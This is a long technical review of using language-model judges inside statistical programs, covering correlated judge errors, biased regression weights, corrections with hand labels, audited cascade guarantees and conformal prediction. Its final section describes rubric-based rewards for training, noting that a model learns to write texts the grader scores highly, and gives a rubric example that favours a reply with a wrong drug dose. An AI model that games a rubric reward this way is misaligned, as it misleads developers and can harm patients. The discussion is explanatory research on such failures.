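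Even varied judges share errors, so combining them helps less than combining independent judges would. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.5 independent ones, and that varying the model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. These studies compare different models on the same question. Errors may well be even more correlated when a single judge answers several questions about one note, because the same model reads the same text each time.

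### How errors shrink a weight

The effect of errors on a weight is easiest to work out for a linear regression with one yes/no question, where the slope is the difference between two averages. Let $m_1$ be the readmission rate of patients who really have a history of drug use, and $m_0$ the rate of those who don't. The true slope is $m_1 - m_0$. The judge's *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of its yes answers that are right, and its *negative predictive value* (NPV) is the same share for its no answers.

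Assume that the errors are unrelated to the outcome: among patients with the same true answer, the judge is no more likely to be wrong about those who return to hospital. The patients with a yes are then a mixture of real drug users and others, and so are the patients with a no:

$$\text{rate after a yes} = \mathrm{PPV}\,m_1 + (1-\mathrm{PPV})\,m_0$$

$$\text{rate after a no} = (1-\mathrm{NPV})\,m_1 + \mathrm{NPV}\,m_0$$

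Subtracting the second from the first gives the slope that the regression finds:

$$(\mathrm{PPV} + \mathrm{NPV} - 1)\,(m_1 - m_0)$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have a history of drug use, and the judge is right about 90% of the users and 90% of the others. It answers yes for 90 users and for 90 of the 900 others, so only half of its yes answers are right (a PPV of 0.50). Of its 820 no answers, 810 are right (an NPV of 0.99). If 40% of users and 20% of the others return to hospital, the true difference is 20 points. But the return rate is 30% among patients the judge marked yes and 20.2% among those it marked no, so the measured difference is just under 10 points.

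The rarer the condition, the greater the loss, even though the judge is right 90% of the time in every row of this table:

| Patients with the condition | PPV | NPV | Slope multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.999 | 0.08 |

*Bayesian models for missing and misclassified variables using integrated nested Laplace approximations* (2024) also reports the 20% loss in the first row, and a loss of only 1% from a 10% error in a continuous measurement. When a condition is rare, false yeses cause nearly all the damage. At 10% prevalence, the factor rises from 0.49 to 0.90 if the judge is made right about 99% of the patients without the condition, but only to 0.52 if it is made right about 99% of the patients with it.

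In a logistic regression the factor is approximate, and the weight in this example falls from 0.98 to 0.52. When there are several questions, errors on one can also distort the weights of others, even those the judge answers perfectly. For example, if drug users often leave without a follow-up appointment, errors on the drug use question shift part of its effect to the appointment question, whose weight comes out too large.

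In *Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling*, Kluger, Lu and colleagues (2025) regressed house prices on income, road length and the brightness of lights at night. When they used estimates from daytime satellite images for the roads and lights, errors in those estimates made the weight on lights consistently too high. Across their experiments, the bias was often not toward zero.

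Shrinkage doesn't harm predictions as long as the judge stays the same. Patients for whom the judge answers yes return 30% of the time, and the smaller weight predicts this correctly. But a reader who takes the weight as the effect of drug use will underestimate that effect by about half.

### Errors that depend on the outcome

When errors are related to the outcome, a weight can be too high or too low. False yeses for sicker patients raise it, as with the earlier question about uncontrolled diabetes. Suppose that drug use has no effect, so that 20% of patients return whether or not they have used drugs. The judge recognizes 90% of the real users, but it wrongly answers yes for 20% of the non-users who will return and 5% of those who will not. Of the patients with a yes from the judge, 33% return, compared with 17% of those with a no. Drug use therefore appears to have a strong effect, even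 though the judge is right about 92% of the patients.

The opposite pattern can reverse a real effect, making drug use appear to protect patients. If 30% of users and 20% of non-users return, and the judge wrongly answers yes for 2% of the non-users who return and 12% of those who do not, the return rates in the judge's data are 17% after a yes and 22% after a no.

*Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) simulates the same problem with the judge supplying the outcome. The judge reads 10,000 patient records to find bad reactions to a new antibiotic, whose true effect on the log-odds of a reaction is 1.0. A judge that flips 15% of the labels at random gives an estimate of 0.62, which is closer to the true effect than the estimates from two more accurate judges. One of these is right 93.6% of the time but misses mostly reactions to the new drug, and it gives 0.37. The other is right 93.8%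 of the time but misses mostly reactions to the old drug, and it gives 1.43.

### Conclusions that depend on the judge

Yang and Wang then repeated two published analyses with eight open-weight models in place of the human annotators. The first was a trial of reading lessons for young children, in which human scores of the pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44. The models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35, all positive and significant. The model whose scores correlated best with the human scores did not give the estimate closest to the original. The second analysis had found that Russian state television mentions officials more often in good economic news than in bad, but this result reversed with two of the eight models.

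Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) did this on a much larger scale in *Large Language Model Hacking*. They collected 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as deciding whether a sentence in a British party manifesto is economically right-wing, and had 18 models label the texts. They tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and again with each model's labels. One hypothesis, for example, was that Conservative manifestos contain more economically right-wing sentences than Labour ones.

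When GPT-4o, the best of the 18 models, did the labeling, 26% of the differences that were not significant with human labels became significant. Of the differences that were significant with human labels, 32% were no longer significant and another 4% changed direction. With the two groups weighted equally, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was 31%, compared with 50% for the smallest models.

These tests treat the label as the outcome, while a hybrid program uses the answers as inputs. But with two yes/no variables, a logistic regression gives the same weight whichever one is the outcome. So the results also apply to a program that predicts a sentence's party from one question, whether the sentence is right-wing. They are only suggestive for programs with several questions.

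Someone who wants a particular result can deliberately cause many more errors than would occur by accident. By choosing among the models and a few prompts, Baumann and colleagues could produce a statistically significant difference for 94% of the hypotheses that had none, and reverse 68% of the real differences. Even with only the seven best models, they could produce a false difference 70% of the time. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a safeguard in which researchers commit to an analysis in advance and run it on the next language model to be released.

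Dallas Card's reply, *Language Model Hacking*, accepts that results vary widely between models but questions what the error rates mean. Some human labels may be wrong where a good model is right. Many of the hypotheses came from splitting the texts automatically, for instance by whether they contain a certain word, and that word can affect a model's label. Results close to the significance threshold also change easily with any method.

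Baumann and colleagues report that the risk was unrelated to how well human annotators agreed, but this finding is weak because they had removed texts on which the annotators disagreed. They also report that prompt style mattered little. It explained less than 1% of the variation that their statistical model captured, and the model captured only 15% of the total.

The models in the study are old, and stronger ones should make fewer errors, but the pattern of the errors can matter more than their number. According to *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), language models that label online discussions are biased toward finding escalation in comments that address someone as "you". Checking the models' agreement with human labels did not reveal this bias.

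### Correcting a weight with hand-labelled examples

If the errors are unrelated to the outcome and their rates are known, the result in the one-question case can be corrected by division. Dividing the observed difference of 9.8 points by 0.49 gives the true difference of 20 points. *Correction of estimator bias in linear regression with categorical covariates* (Dias, Motta and Aono, 2025) derives a correction from error rates for linear regression in general. But when errors follow the pattern under study, as in the online discussions, correcting for the measured error rates does not remove the bias.

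*Prediction-powered inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) corrects a judge's estimate without any assumption about the errors. Suppose a judge finds drug use in 18% of a hospital's notes. A nurse reads a random sample of the notes and finds it in 10%, while the judge found it in 19% of the same sample. The judge is 9 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for the hospital is 18 − 9 = 9%.

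Kluger and colleagues apply the same idea to regressions whose inputs contain errors, which is the situation in a hybrid program. For 10,000 notes, with invented results, the steps are:

1. Pick 500 notes at random and have a nurse answer the question for each.
2. Fit the regression to the judge's answers on the other 9,500 notes. The weight is 0.52, which is precise but biased.
3. Fit the regression twice on the 500 notes, once with the nurse's answers and once with the judge's. The weights are 1.05 and 0.60, so the judge's errors lower the weight by about 0.45.
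4. Add this difference to the first weight, which gives 0.97.

In symbols, with $\hat w$ for a fitted weight,

$$\hat w_{\text{corrected}} = \lambda\,\hat w_{\text{judge, rest}} + \big(\hat w_{\text{nurse, sample}} - \lambda\,\hat w_{\text{judge, sample}}\big)$$

The steps above use $\lambda = 1$. A smaller value relies less on the judge, and at 0 only the nurse's answers count. The data determine the best value. To get a confidence interval, the program repeats the whole calculation on a few thousand random resamples of the notes.

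However bad the judge is, with enough data, 90% of studies will produce a 90% interval that contains the weight we would get if the nurse labelled every note. With the best $\lambda$, the interval is also no wider than one from the hand-labelled notes alone. Kluger and colleagues ran seven experiments, each with 5,000 to 10,000 examples, of which 500 to 1,000 were accurately measured. They found that the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, or slightly more often.

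When the judge supplies the outcome and the inputs are known exactly, researchers can use *design-based supervised learning* instead. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, replace each text's outcome with

$$\tilde Y = \hat g + \frac{R}{\pi}\,(Y - \hat g)$$

Here $\hat g$ is a prediction based on the judge's label and other information, $Y$ is the expert's label, $R$ is 1 if an expert labelled the text and 0 if not, and $\pi$ is the probability of choosing that text for labelling. If experts label 100 of 10,000 texts at random, $\pi$ is 0.01, so each error they find counts 100 times to account for the unchecked texts. The regression then uses $\tilde Y$ as the outcome. The method works however biased the judge is, as long as the researchers know $\pi$ and every text could be chosen.

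Ignoring wrong answers can bias the program's result and make its confidence intervals unreliable. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. In another test, they estimated the share of misinformation in 500 texts. A language model's labels were 78% accurate and gave an estimate that was off by 9 percentage points. Correcting the estimate with 100 expert labels removed the bias and left a typical error of 4.3 points. Using the 100 expert labels alone gave a typical error of 5.0 points, and reducing it to 4.3 without the language model would have taken about 35 more expert labels.

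Baumann and colleagues found even less benefit from the corrections, which reduced false positives but missed many more real differences than uncorrected labels did. Using 1,000 human labels alone led to wrong conclusions about 20% of the time, which was better on average than any method that included the models' labels. This surprised Card, who expected the correction to usually beat human labels alone, as it should in theory, and who wonders whether a few unusual cases distorted the average. Card also cites a study by Eddie Yang and others, which found that design-based supervised learning usually needs about 800 to 1,000 human labels before it becomes worthwhile.

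*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* gives a more optimistic estimate, that labels for 5–10% of a collection are typically enough. For a program fitted to 1,000 hospital notes, that would be 50 to 100 notes. If one patient in ten has a history of drug use, the sample would include only five to ten such patients, too few to estimate a weight with any precision. The hospital could label a larger share of the notes the judge marked yes, as long as it records each note's chance of selection and weights the labelled notes accordingly. At two minutes per note, labelling 500 notes would take a nurse about 17 hours.

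The corrected weight is meant for the nurse's answers. If a program still uses the judge's answers, the corrected weight would overestimate the risk of every patient for whom the judge answers yes, so the uncorrected weight of 0.52 is better.

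## What statistical guarantees can be given?

The corrections in the previous section make weights and averages more reliable, but they don't help someone who needs the individual answers. A shop that wants every complaint about delivery from a table of a million reviews needs to know how many the judge will miss, and how many of the reviews it returns won't be delivery complaints.

Database researchers study this problem because a database filter can now be written as a sentence. An ordinary filter keeps rows where, for example, `amount <= 200`, while a *semantic filter* keeps rows for which a language model judges a condition such as "The review complains about delivery" to be true. Snowflake and Google's BigQuery both offer semantic filters.

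*Semantic Operators* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2024) defines a family of these operations, which also includes joining, ranking and grouping rows by criteria written in words. For each operation, it specifies a "gold algorithm", a slow reference procedure whose output counts as correct. For a filter, the gold algorithm runs a strong language model, the *oracle*, on each row separately.

Databases need such a reference because their usual rules don't carry over to semantic filters. A database speeds up ordinary queries by applying the filters in whichever order is fastest. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEMA* that swapping two semantic filters is safe only under restrictive conditions, such as when the model reads each row separately at temperature 0.

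### A cheap model for the easy rows

Asking the oracle about a million rows is slow and expensive. LOTUS, the system that Patel and colleagues built, uses a *cascade*, in which a cheaper model handles the easy rows:

1. A small language model, the *proxy*, reads every row $x$ and gives it a score $A(x)$ between 0 and 1, based on the probability of the answer "True".
2. The program draws a sample of rows, favoring high scores, and the oracle labels them.
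3. Using the sample, the program chooses a lower threshold $\tau_-$ and an upper threshold $\tau_+$.
4. The program accepts every row that scores at least $\tau_+$, rejects every row below $\tau_-$, and sends the rows in between to the oracle.

Suppose the oracle would answer yes for 1,000 of 10,000 reviews, and the thresholds are 0.2 and 0.9:

| Proxy score | Reviews | Oracle would say yes | What the program does |
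|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 600 | 580 | accepts all |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | 1,900 | 380 | asks the oracle |
| below 0.2 | 7,500 | 40 | rejects all |

The program returns 600 + 380 = 980 reviews, and the oracle agrees with 960 of them. Precision is 960/980, or 98%, and recall is 960/1,000, or 96%. Apart from the sample, the oracle reads only 1,900 reviews.

The user sets a target $\gamma$ for precision and for recall, and an allowed failure probability $\delta$. The thresholds then have to satisfy

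$$\Pr\big[\text{precision} \ge \gamma_P \ \text{ and } \ \text{recall} \ge \gamma_R\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The probability is over the random choice of sample, because an unlucky sample can make bad thresholds look good. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\delta = 0.05$, at most one run in 20 should miss either target.

The savings vary widely. In a fact-checking task with 1,000 claims, the cascade reduced the running time from 329 to 190 seconds, and accuracy fell from 91.2% to 91.0%. In another task, LOTUS matched 250 medical articles with some 24,000 possible drug reactions. The gold algorithm would have needed about 6.1 million calls to check every pair. LOTUS used about 5,600, with text embeddings instead of a small language model as the proxy. Patel and colleagues call this a 1,000-fold saving, but they estimated the gold algorithm's calls without running it on this task, so they could not check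 how closely LOTUS's results matched it.

The guarantee was tested for the fact-checking filter. Over 50 runs with both targets set to 0.9, the fraction of runs in which the cascade missed a target was below $\delta$.

### An audit of the guarantees

*ACTIS* (Marchant, Borovica-Gajic and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, which ran every system 1,000 times at each setting on 42 benchmarks. Each benchmark combined a dataset, a question and a proxy. On most benchmarks the oracle was GPT-5.6-terra, and the proxy was either the cheaper GPT-5.6-luna or the small open-weight model Llama-3.2-1B. A system failed a benchmark if it missed its target significantly more often than $\delta$.

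The table shows the share of benchmarks that each system failed with $\delta = 0.05$. ScaleDoc is a cascade whose proxy is a small network trained for each question, and it targets an F1 score instead of separate precision and recall. BARGAIN is a cascade from another group, and ACTIS is Marchant and colleagues' own.

| Target | LOTUS | ScaleDoc | BARGAIN | ACTIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 71% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
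| 0.80 | 76% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 83% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 64% | 0% | 0% |

These failures were substantial. On the benchmarks where LOTUS failed to meet the 0.95 target, it fell short in 86% of runs on average. Across all the benchmarks, the lower of its precision and recall had a median of 0.60 and a minimum of 0.19. ScaleDoc's median F1 was 0.945, just below the target, but its lowest was 0.09.

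One likely cause in LOTUS is its formula for uncertainty, which estimates the standard deviation of a yes/no result as $\sqrt{\hat\mu(1-\hat\mu)}$, where $\hat\mu$ is the share of yeses in the sample. If the 20 highest-scoring rows in the sample are all yeses, $\hat\mu$ is 1 and the formula gives zero uncertainty. But even if only 90% of such rows were yeses, all 20 would be yeses 12% of the time ($0.9^{20}$). When estimating precision, LOTUS's code also omits a correction for favoring high-scoring rows.

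ScaleDoc's mathematical analysis does not account for trying many thresholds and keeping the one that looks best. The released code does not take $\delta$, the allowed risk of failure, as an input, so choosing a smaller $\delta$ has no effect.

Marchant and colleagues found these problems by reading the papers and the code, and did not test how much each one contributed. They also ran their own faster version of LOTUS's threshold routine, and they have a competing system, ACTIS, to promote. But BARGAIN passed the same audit, so ACTIS was not the only system that could pass. The results don't contradict Patel and colleagues' own test, which used one dataset, because LOTUS did meet its guarantee on 17% of the benchmarks at the 0.90 target.

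### How to choose thresholds safely

ACTIS considers 50 lower and 500 upper thresholds, or 25,000 pairs. If it tested every pair with a 5% risk of error, some bad pairs would almost certainly pass. The standard remedy, dividing the 5% by 25,000, would require a very large sample.

ACTIS avoids most of this penalty by testing the thresholds in order. It starts with a lower threshold that rejects nothing, and so cannot miss any yeses, and raises it one step at a time until a test fails. Recall can only fall as the threshold rises, so every threshold after the first bad one is bad too. ACTIS can therefore choose a bad threshold only if it accepts the first bad one, and the test limits the chance of this to $\delta/2$. It then lowers the upper threshold from the top in the same way, using the other half of $\delta$, which it divides by 50 because this step depends on which lower threshold it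 chose.

Another danger is checking the results after each batch of labels and stopping as soon as they look good. Each check is another chance to be fooled. ACTIS uses tests that remain valid however often someone looks, and the simplest of these works like a series of bets. To test whether a lower threshold keeps at least 95% of the oracle's yeses, imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets on every yes in the sample. Let $Z_i$ be 1 if the $i$-th yes scores above the threshold and 0 if not. After $t$ bets of size $\lambda$, the gambler has

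$$M_t = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda\,(Z_i - 0.95)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, a row above the threshold multiplies the money by 1.025, and a row below it by 0.525. If the true recall is exactly 95%, the average multiplier is 1, and if the recall is lower, the gambler loses money on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching $40 is at most 1 in 40, which is $\delta/2$ when $\delta = 0.05$. The program can therefore accept the threshold once the money reaches $40, which takes at least 150 yeses with bets of this size. ACTIS adjusts the size of the bets as the labels come in.

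This test has a strict guarantee for samples of any size, but it works slowly when the sample favors some rows over others. The default version of ACTIS therefore uses an approximation that is exact only for very large samples, and adds safeguards so that a short streak of successes isn't enough. At a $\delta$ of 5%, it missed its targets in up to 23% of runs without the safeguards and up to 4.3% with them. The strict version, ACTIS-U, missed them in at most 0.2% of runs.

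ACTIS stops sampling when another batch of labels would probably cost more than it saves. The table gives the percentage of rows sent to the oracle on five benchmarks, with targets of 0.95 and a $\delta$ of 0.05. "Minimum" is the percentage someone would need to send if they already knew all the oracle's answers, and an asterisk marks a failed guarantee.

| Dataset and proxy | Yeses | Minimum | ACTIS | BARGAIN | LOTUS |
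|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed, GPT-5.6-luna | 79% | 0.0 | 15.3 | 24.8 | 9.4* |
| ImageNet, image network | 0.1% | 0.0 | 19.6 | 100.0 | 5.1 |
| Reviews, GPT-5.6-luna | 6% | 10.2 | 32.8 | 65.3 | 7.4* |
| Court, GPT-5.6-luna | 65% | 44.5 | 80.2 | 94.0 | 22.3* |
| Reviews, Llama-3.2-1B | 6% | 89.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 77.2* |

On every benchmark except ImageNet and PubMed, LOTUS made fewer calls than the minimum needed to meet the targets, so it saved calls by missing them. On PubMed the proxy was accurate enough to use alone, but proving this still took labels for 15% of the rows. ACTIS made no more calls than BARGAIN on 39 of the 42 benchmarks. Its advantage was largest on ImageNet, where only one photograph in 1,000 met the condition and BARGAIN's random sampling rarely found any.

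With the weak proxy in the last row, a valid guarantee saves almost nothing. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows why, using a set of film reviews. Nearly all the proxy's scores lay between 0.80 and 0.85, and positive reviews did not reliably score higher than negative ones, so no threshold could separate them.

CSV, the alternative from Hou and colleagues, groups rows with similar embeddings instead of using a proxy. It asks the language model about a few rows in each group and gives the rest the majority answer. If the answers are mixed, it divides the group further. Hou and colleagues report 1.28 to 355 times fewer calls than earlier methods and give a guarantee on the error. Marchant and colleagues dispute the proof and object that the guarantee covers only accuracy within each group. If 1% of the reviews in a group complain about delivery, answering no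 for all of them is 99% accurate but misses every complaint. Marchant and colleagues did not include CSV in their audit.

### Agreement with the oracle is not correctness

Even a sound cascade guarantees only that its results resemble the oracle's. Patel and colleagues note that in practice the oracle may be the strongest language model a user has. In their fact-checking task, the gold algorithm was wrong about 9% of the claims. In most of Marchant and colleagues' benchmarks, the "ground truth" consists of GPT-5.6-terra's answers with reasoning switched off.

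The oracle may also interpret the question differently from the user. Suppose the shop is looking for reviews about late and lost parcels, and 600 of the 1,000 reviews that the oracle accepts are about those. The other 400 are complaints about the price of delivery. A cascade that matched the oracle perfectly would have a precision of 100% measured against the oracle but 60% measured against what the shop meant, and raising $\gamma$ or lowering $\delta$ would not change that.

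The oracle can be a person instead of a language model. If a person labelled the sampled rows and the rows between the thresholds, the guarantee would apply to that person's reading of the question. For the reviews with the better proxy, ACTIS would need about 3,300 labels, or 27 hours of work at 30 seconds each. This assumes that the proxy predicts the person's answers as well as it predicts the language model's.

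### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* needs far fewer human labels because it can leave some cases undecided. It returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a yes/no question, the set {yes, no} means "unclear".

To calibrate the question about drug use, a nurse answers it for 99 discharge notes chosen at random. For each note, the program computes a score of 1 minus the probability that the judge gave to the nurse's answer, so a high score means that the judge did badly. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, $q$. For a new note $x$, it then keeps every answer that would score no more than $q$:

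$$S(x) = \{\,a : 1 - p(a \mid x) \le q\,\}$$

If $q$ is 0.7, the set includes every answer whose probability is at least 0.3. A note with a 0.95 probability of yes gets {yes}, and one with a 0.6 probability of yes gets {yes, no}.

The method works with any judge, however poor or overconfident, but a poor one produces more sets that contain both answers. The proof requires only that the calibration notes and the new note are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. Exchangeability makes the new note's score equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

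The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples, but the hospital has only one. With 99 notes in that sample, the true rate for later patients will usually be between 83% and 95%. A cascade's guarantee accounts for the risk of an unlucky sample separately, through $\delta$.

The guarantee also averages over patients. If one patient in ten has a history of drug use, the sets could omit "yes" for all of them and still be right 90% of the time. The hospital can prevent this by calibrating separately on the notes the nurse marked "yes" and those marked "no". But the nurse would have to read about 1,000 notes to find 99 marked "yes".

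### Passing sets through a program

When a program receives sets of answers, it can compute its result for every combination and return the set of results. *Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Barnaby, Chen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a handwritten ledger. A program has to count the entries over 5 dollars, and a neural network reads the four digits as {3}, {0, 8}, {6, 9} and {7}. The third digit is over 5 whether it is a 6 or a 9, so the count depends only on the second. The count is 2 if that digit is a 0 and 3 if it is an 8, so the program returns {2, 3}.

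The same thing happens in the invented readmission program. If a patient has no follow-up appointment and does not have uncontrolled diabetes, and the set for drug use is {yes, no}, the probability of readmission is either 0.50 or 0.23. A hospital that phones everyone above 0.3 has to settle the drug-use question before it can decide whether to phone. For a patient whose first two answers are yes and whose set for diabetes is {yes, no}, the probability is either 0.62 or 0.50, and the hospital phones either way.

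If every set contains the right answer, the set of results contains what the program would compute with perfect answers. With three questions at 90% each, the chance that every set contains the right answer could be as low as 70%, by the union bound from the previous section. Guaranteeing 90% for the whole program this way would require an error rate of only about 3.3% per question, which makes the sets larger. It is better to calibrate all three questions together by giving each note the worst of its three scores. A single $q$ then covers all the answers at once, but the nurse has to answer every question for every calibration note.

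Recall guarantees for separate filters may not hold when the filters are combined. Suppose 1,000 reviews complain about delivery and 50 of them also ask for a refund. A delivery filter with 95% recall may miss 50 complaints, and in the worst case these are the 50 that also ask for a refund. A search for reviews that do both would then find none, even though the delivery filter met its recall target.

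Barnaby and colleagues' system, SmartLabel, uses sets of possible results to search for programs. One user wants to crop photographs to show each person holding a baseball bat, and gives an example of the result. The correct program looks for people next to bats, but the object detector misses one of the bats, so the program's output doesn't match the example. An ordinary search rejects the program, even though its output would match if the detector had found every bat. SmartLabel keeps a program as long as the user's example is among its possible results.

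This leaves many wrong programs as well, so SmartLabel asks the user questions to eliminate them. In the ledger example, the user has said that the right count is 2, and four programs could still give that result. An answer of 0 for the second digit would rule out one of them, and an answer of 8 would rule out two. A question about the third digit might rule out none, so SmartLabel asks about the second. On 112 tasks, it found the intended program 98% of the time, after an average of 4.9 questions, while earlier methods found it at most 65% of the time.

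Trying every combination of labels soon takes a lot of computation, since five images with four possible labels each have 1,024 combinations. SmartLabel reduces the number by working backwards from the user's example to rule out impossible labels. Known rules can also exclude combinations. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Neurosymbolic Conformal Classification*, combine conformal prediction with prior knowledge about which outputs are possible, and *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (2026) applies the same idea to concept-based models.

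### A guarantee for the wrong quantity

A conformal guarantee can be valid and still not cover what a reader cares about. *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Li and Huai, 2026) applies the conformal method to the labels used to train an image bottleneck. GPT-3 lists concepts that should help to recognize each class, and an object detector looks for them in each training image. The program keeps a concept if the detector's confidence is at least $1-\lambda$.

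Li and Huai choose $\lambda$ using three losses. The first compares how similar the kept concepts are to the image with how similar the other classes' concepts are. The second measures how well the kept concepts represent the full list for the class, and the third penalizes redundancy. For each loss, they take the smallest $\lambda$ for which the average over $N$ calibration images is at most

$$\alpha - \frac{1-\alpha}{N}$$

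where $\alpha$ is the chosen limit, and then use the largest of the three values. If new images are exchangeable with the calibration images, each expected loss is at most its $\alpha$.

The resulting model was slightly more accurate than the best earlier one on the bird photographs (75.5% against 74.4%). But the guarantee does not cover whether a concept is actually in the picture. All three losses are computed from similarities between embeddings, not from human labels of concepts. Adding a concept never raises any of them, even if the concept is absent from the image. So if the detector wrongly reports yellow eyes, keeping that concept can only help meet the limits.

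Li and Huai report that the losses stayed within the limits on all three datasets, but they measured the losses on the calibration images. They had chosen $\lambda$ to meet the limits on those same images, so the result was inevitable. The guarantee also applies only to the training labels. Building a concept set requires the image's true class, which the model does not have when it makes a prediction.

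### What breaks a guarantee

A cascade's guarantee covers only the table the program sampled from. If the shop tunes its thresholds on summer reviews and reuses them in December, when more parcels are late and customers describe the problem differently, the guarantee no longer applies. Conformal prediction's guarantee extends to new cases only if they are exchangeable with the old ones. If the hospital adopts a template that lists every past diagnosis at the top of a note, the judge may make more mistakes, and the sets will then contain the right answer less often than promised. The program's output would not show this, so someone has to keep labelling a few new notes to detect it.

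Changing a model has a similar effect. A new version of the proxy may give 0.9 to rows that used to get 0.7, so the old thresholds accept different rows. If the oracle changes, the guarantee still describes agreement with the old one. With conformal prediction, the hospital can keep the nurse's answers, but it has to run the new judge on the calibration notes and compute $q$ again. The hospital also has to do this if it rewords the question, and if the meaning has changed, the nurse has to answer again.

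Reusing the calibration data is an easy mistake to make. Suppose developers try 20 wordings of the drug use question and keep the one whose answers best match the nurse's on the 99 notes. Part of that match is luck, so the scores on those notes are lower than they would be on new notes, $q$ is too small, and the sets omit the right answer too often. Marchant and colleagues describe the same error in Stretto, which uses a sample to choose an efficient way to run a filter and then estimates the accuracy of that choice on the same sample. Another system, SUPG-IT, updates its thresholds as new data arrive but uses formulas that are valid only if the data are analyzed once.

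Methods for finding questions are especially prone to this error because many of them use the program's mistakes on labelled examples to improve the wording. Those examples must not include the calibration notes. If the developers reword a question to fix the calibrated program's mistakes on those notes, they need new notes for the next calibration.

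## What happens when the answers become a training target?

None of the texts in the examples so far depend on the program that reads them. A nurse, for instance, writes the same discharge note whatever the readmission program does with it. But when developers use a program's result to train a language model, the model learns to write texts that the program scores highly.

Developers do this with graded checklists called *rubrics*. A rubric lists written criteria for a reply, a judge decides which ones the reply meets, and a weighted sum usually turns the answers into a score. The readmission program has the same form. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) calls rubrics standard practice for evaluating generated text. In training, the score becomes the *reward*, the number that reinforcement learning trains the model to increase.

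### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, which OpenAI built to train a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests politely and answer harmless ones. Developers usually have people compare replies, then train a network, the *reward model*, to predict which replies people prefer. But annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. Some of OpenAI's annotators favored replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people in other countries.

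Mu and colleagues broke their policy into propositions about a reply, such as "contains a short apology" or "contains judgmental language". A grader model gives each one a soft answer, the probability of yes. The team tuned the grader's prompts by hand on 518 replies that they had labelled themselves. The total reward for a reply $c$ to a request $p$ is

$$R_{\text{total}}(p,c) = R_{\text{model}}(p,c) + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(p,c)$$

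The first term comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness ratings. The $\phi_i$ are the grader's answers and some combinations of them, such as the probability that a reply is an ideal refusal.

To fit the weights, the team generated four replies of known quality for each request. For a dangerous request, these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a reply with the forbidden content. For every pair in which reply $a$ should rank above reply $b$, the fitting procedure minimizes

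$$\max\big(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(p,b) - R_{\text{total}}(p,a)\big)$$

which is zero only when the better reply leads by at least 1. There are only about 20 weights for each type of reply, so this takes a couple of minutes on a laptop.

In a blind evaluation by people, 97.3% of the resulting model's replies had no forbidden content, and the model answered 97.0% of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety comparisons produced no forbidden content but answered only 84.7% of harmless requests. The largest grader judged 94% of the propositions correctly and the smallest 44%, and training with smaller graders produced models that refused more harmless requests.

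### A rubric for each question

A fixed list works for refusals, but good medical advice depends on the question. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, therefore has separate criteria for each of its 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it. Clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, just under ten per conversation, and a language model applies them.

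Some evidence suggests that strong models can apply written criteria about as well as people. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared three frontier models with human graders on medical and science criteria. The models' F1 scores were between 79% and 81%, within the range of agreement between human graders.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such checklists for training. For each question, a language model read a reference answer, then wrote the criteria and assigned each an importance. One question is how much bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a 65 kg patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. The table shows a shortened rubric for this question, with two invented replies. Reply A explains everything well but recommends the wrong dose, 500 milliequivalents (mEq). Reply B recommends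 the correct dose and adds one sentence about the danger of correcting the acidity too quickly.

| The reply … | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| applies the formula for the full dose | 5 | yes | no |
| recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | no | yes |
| explains why doctors correct only part at first | 4 | yes | yes |
| shows the calculation step by step | 3 | yes | no |
| uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | yes | no |
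| interprets the base deficit | 2 | yes | no |
| fails to mention the danger of overcorrection | −1 | no | no |

A common formula divides the points earned by the sum of the positive weights, which is 22 here. Reply A gets 17/22, or 0.77, and Reply B gets 9/22, or 0.41. Training on this reward would favor Reply A, which has the wrong dose.

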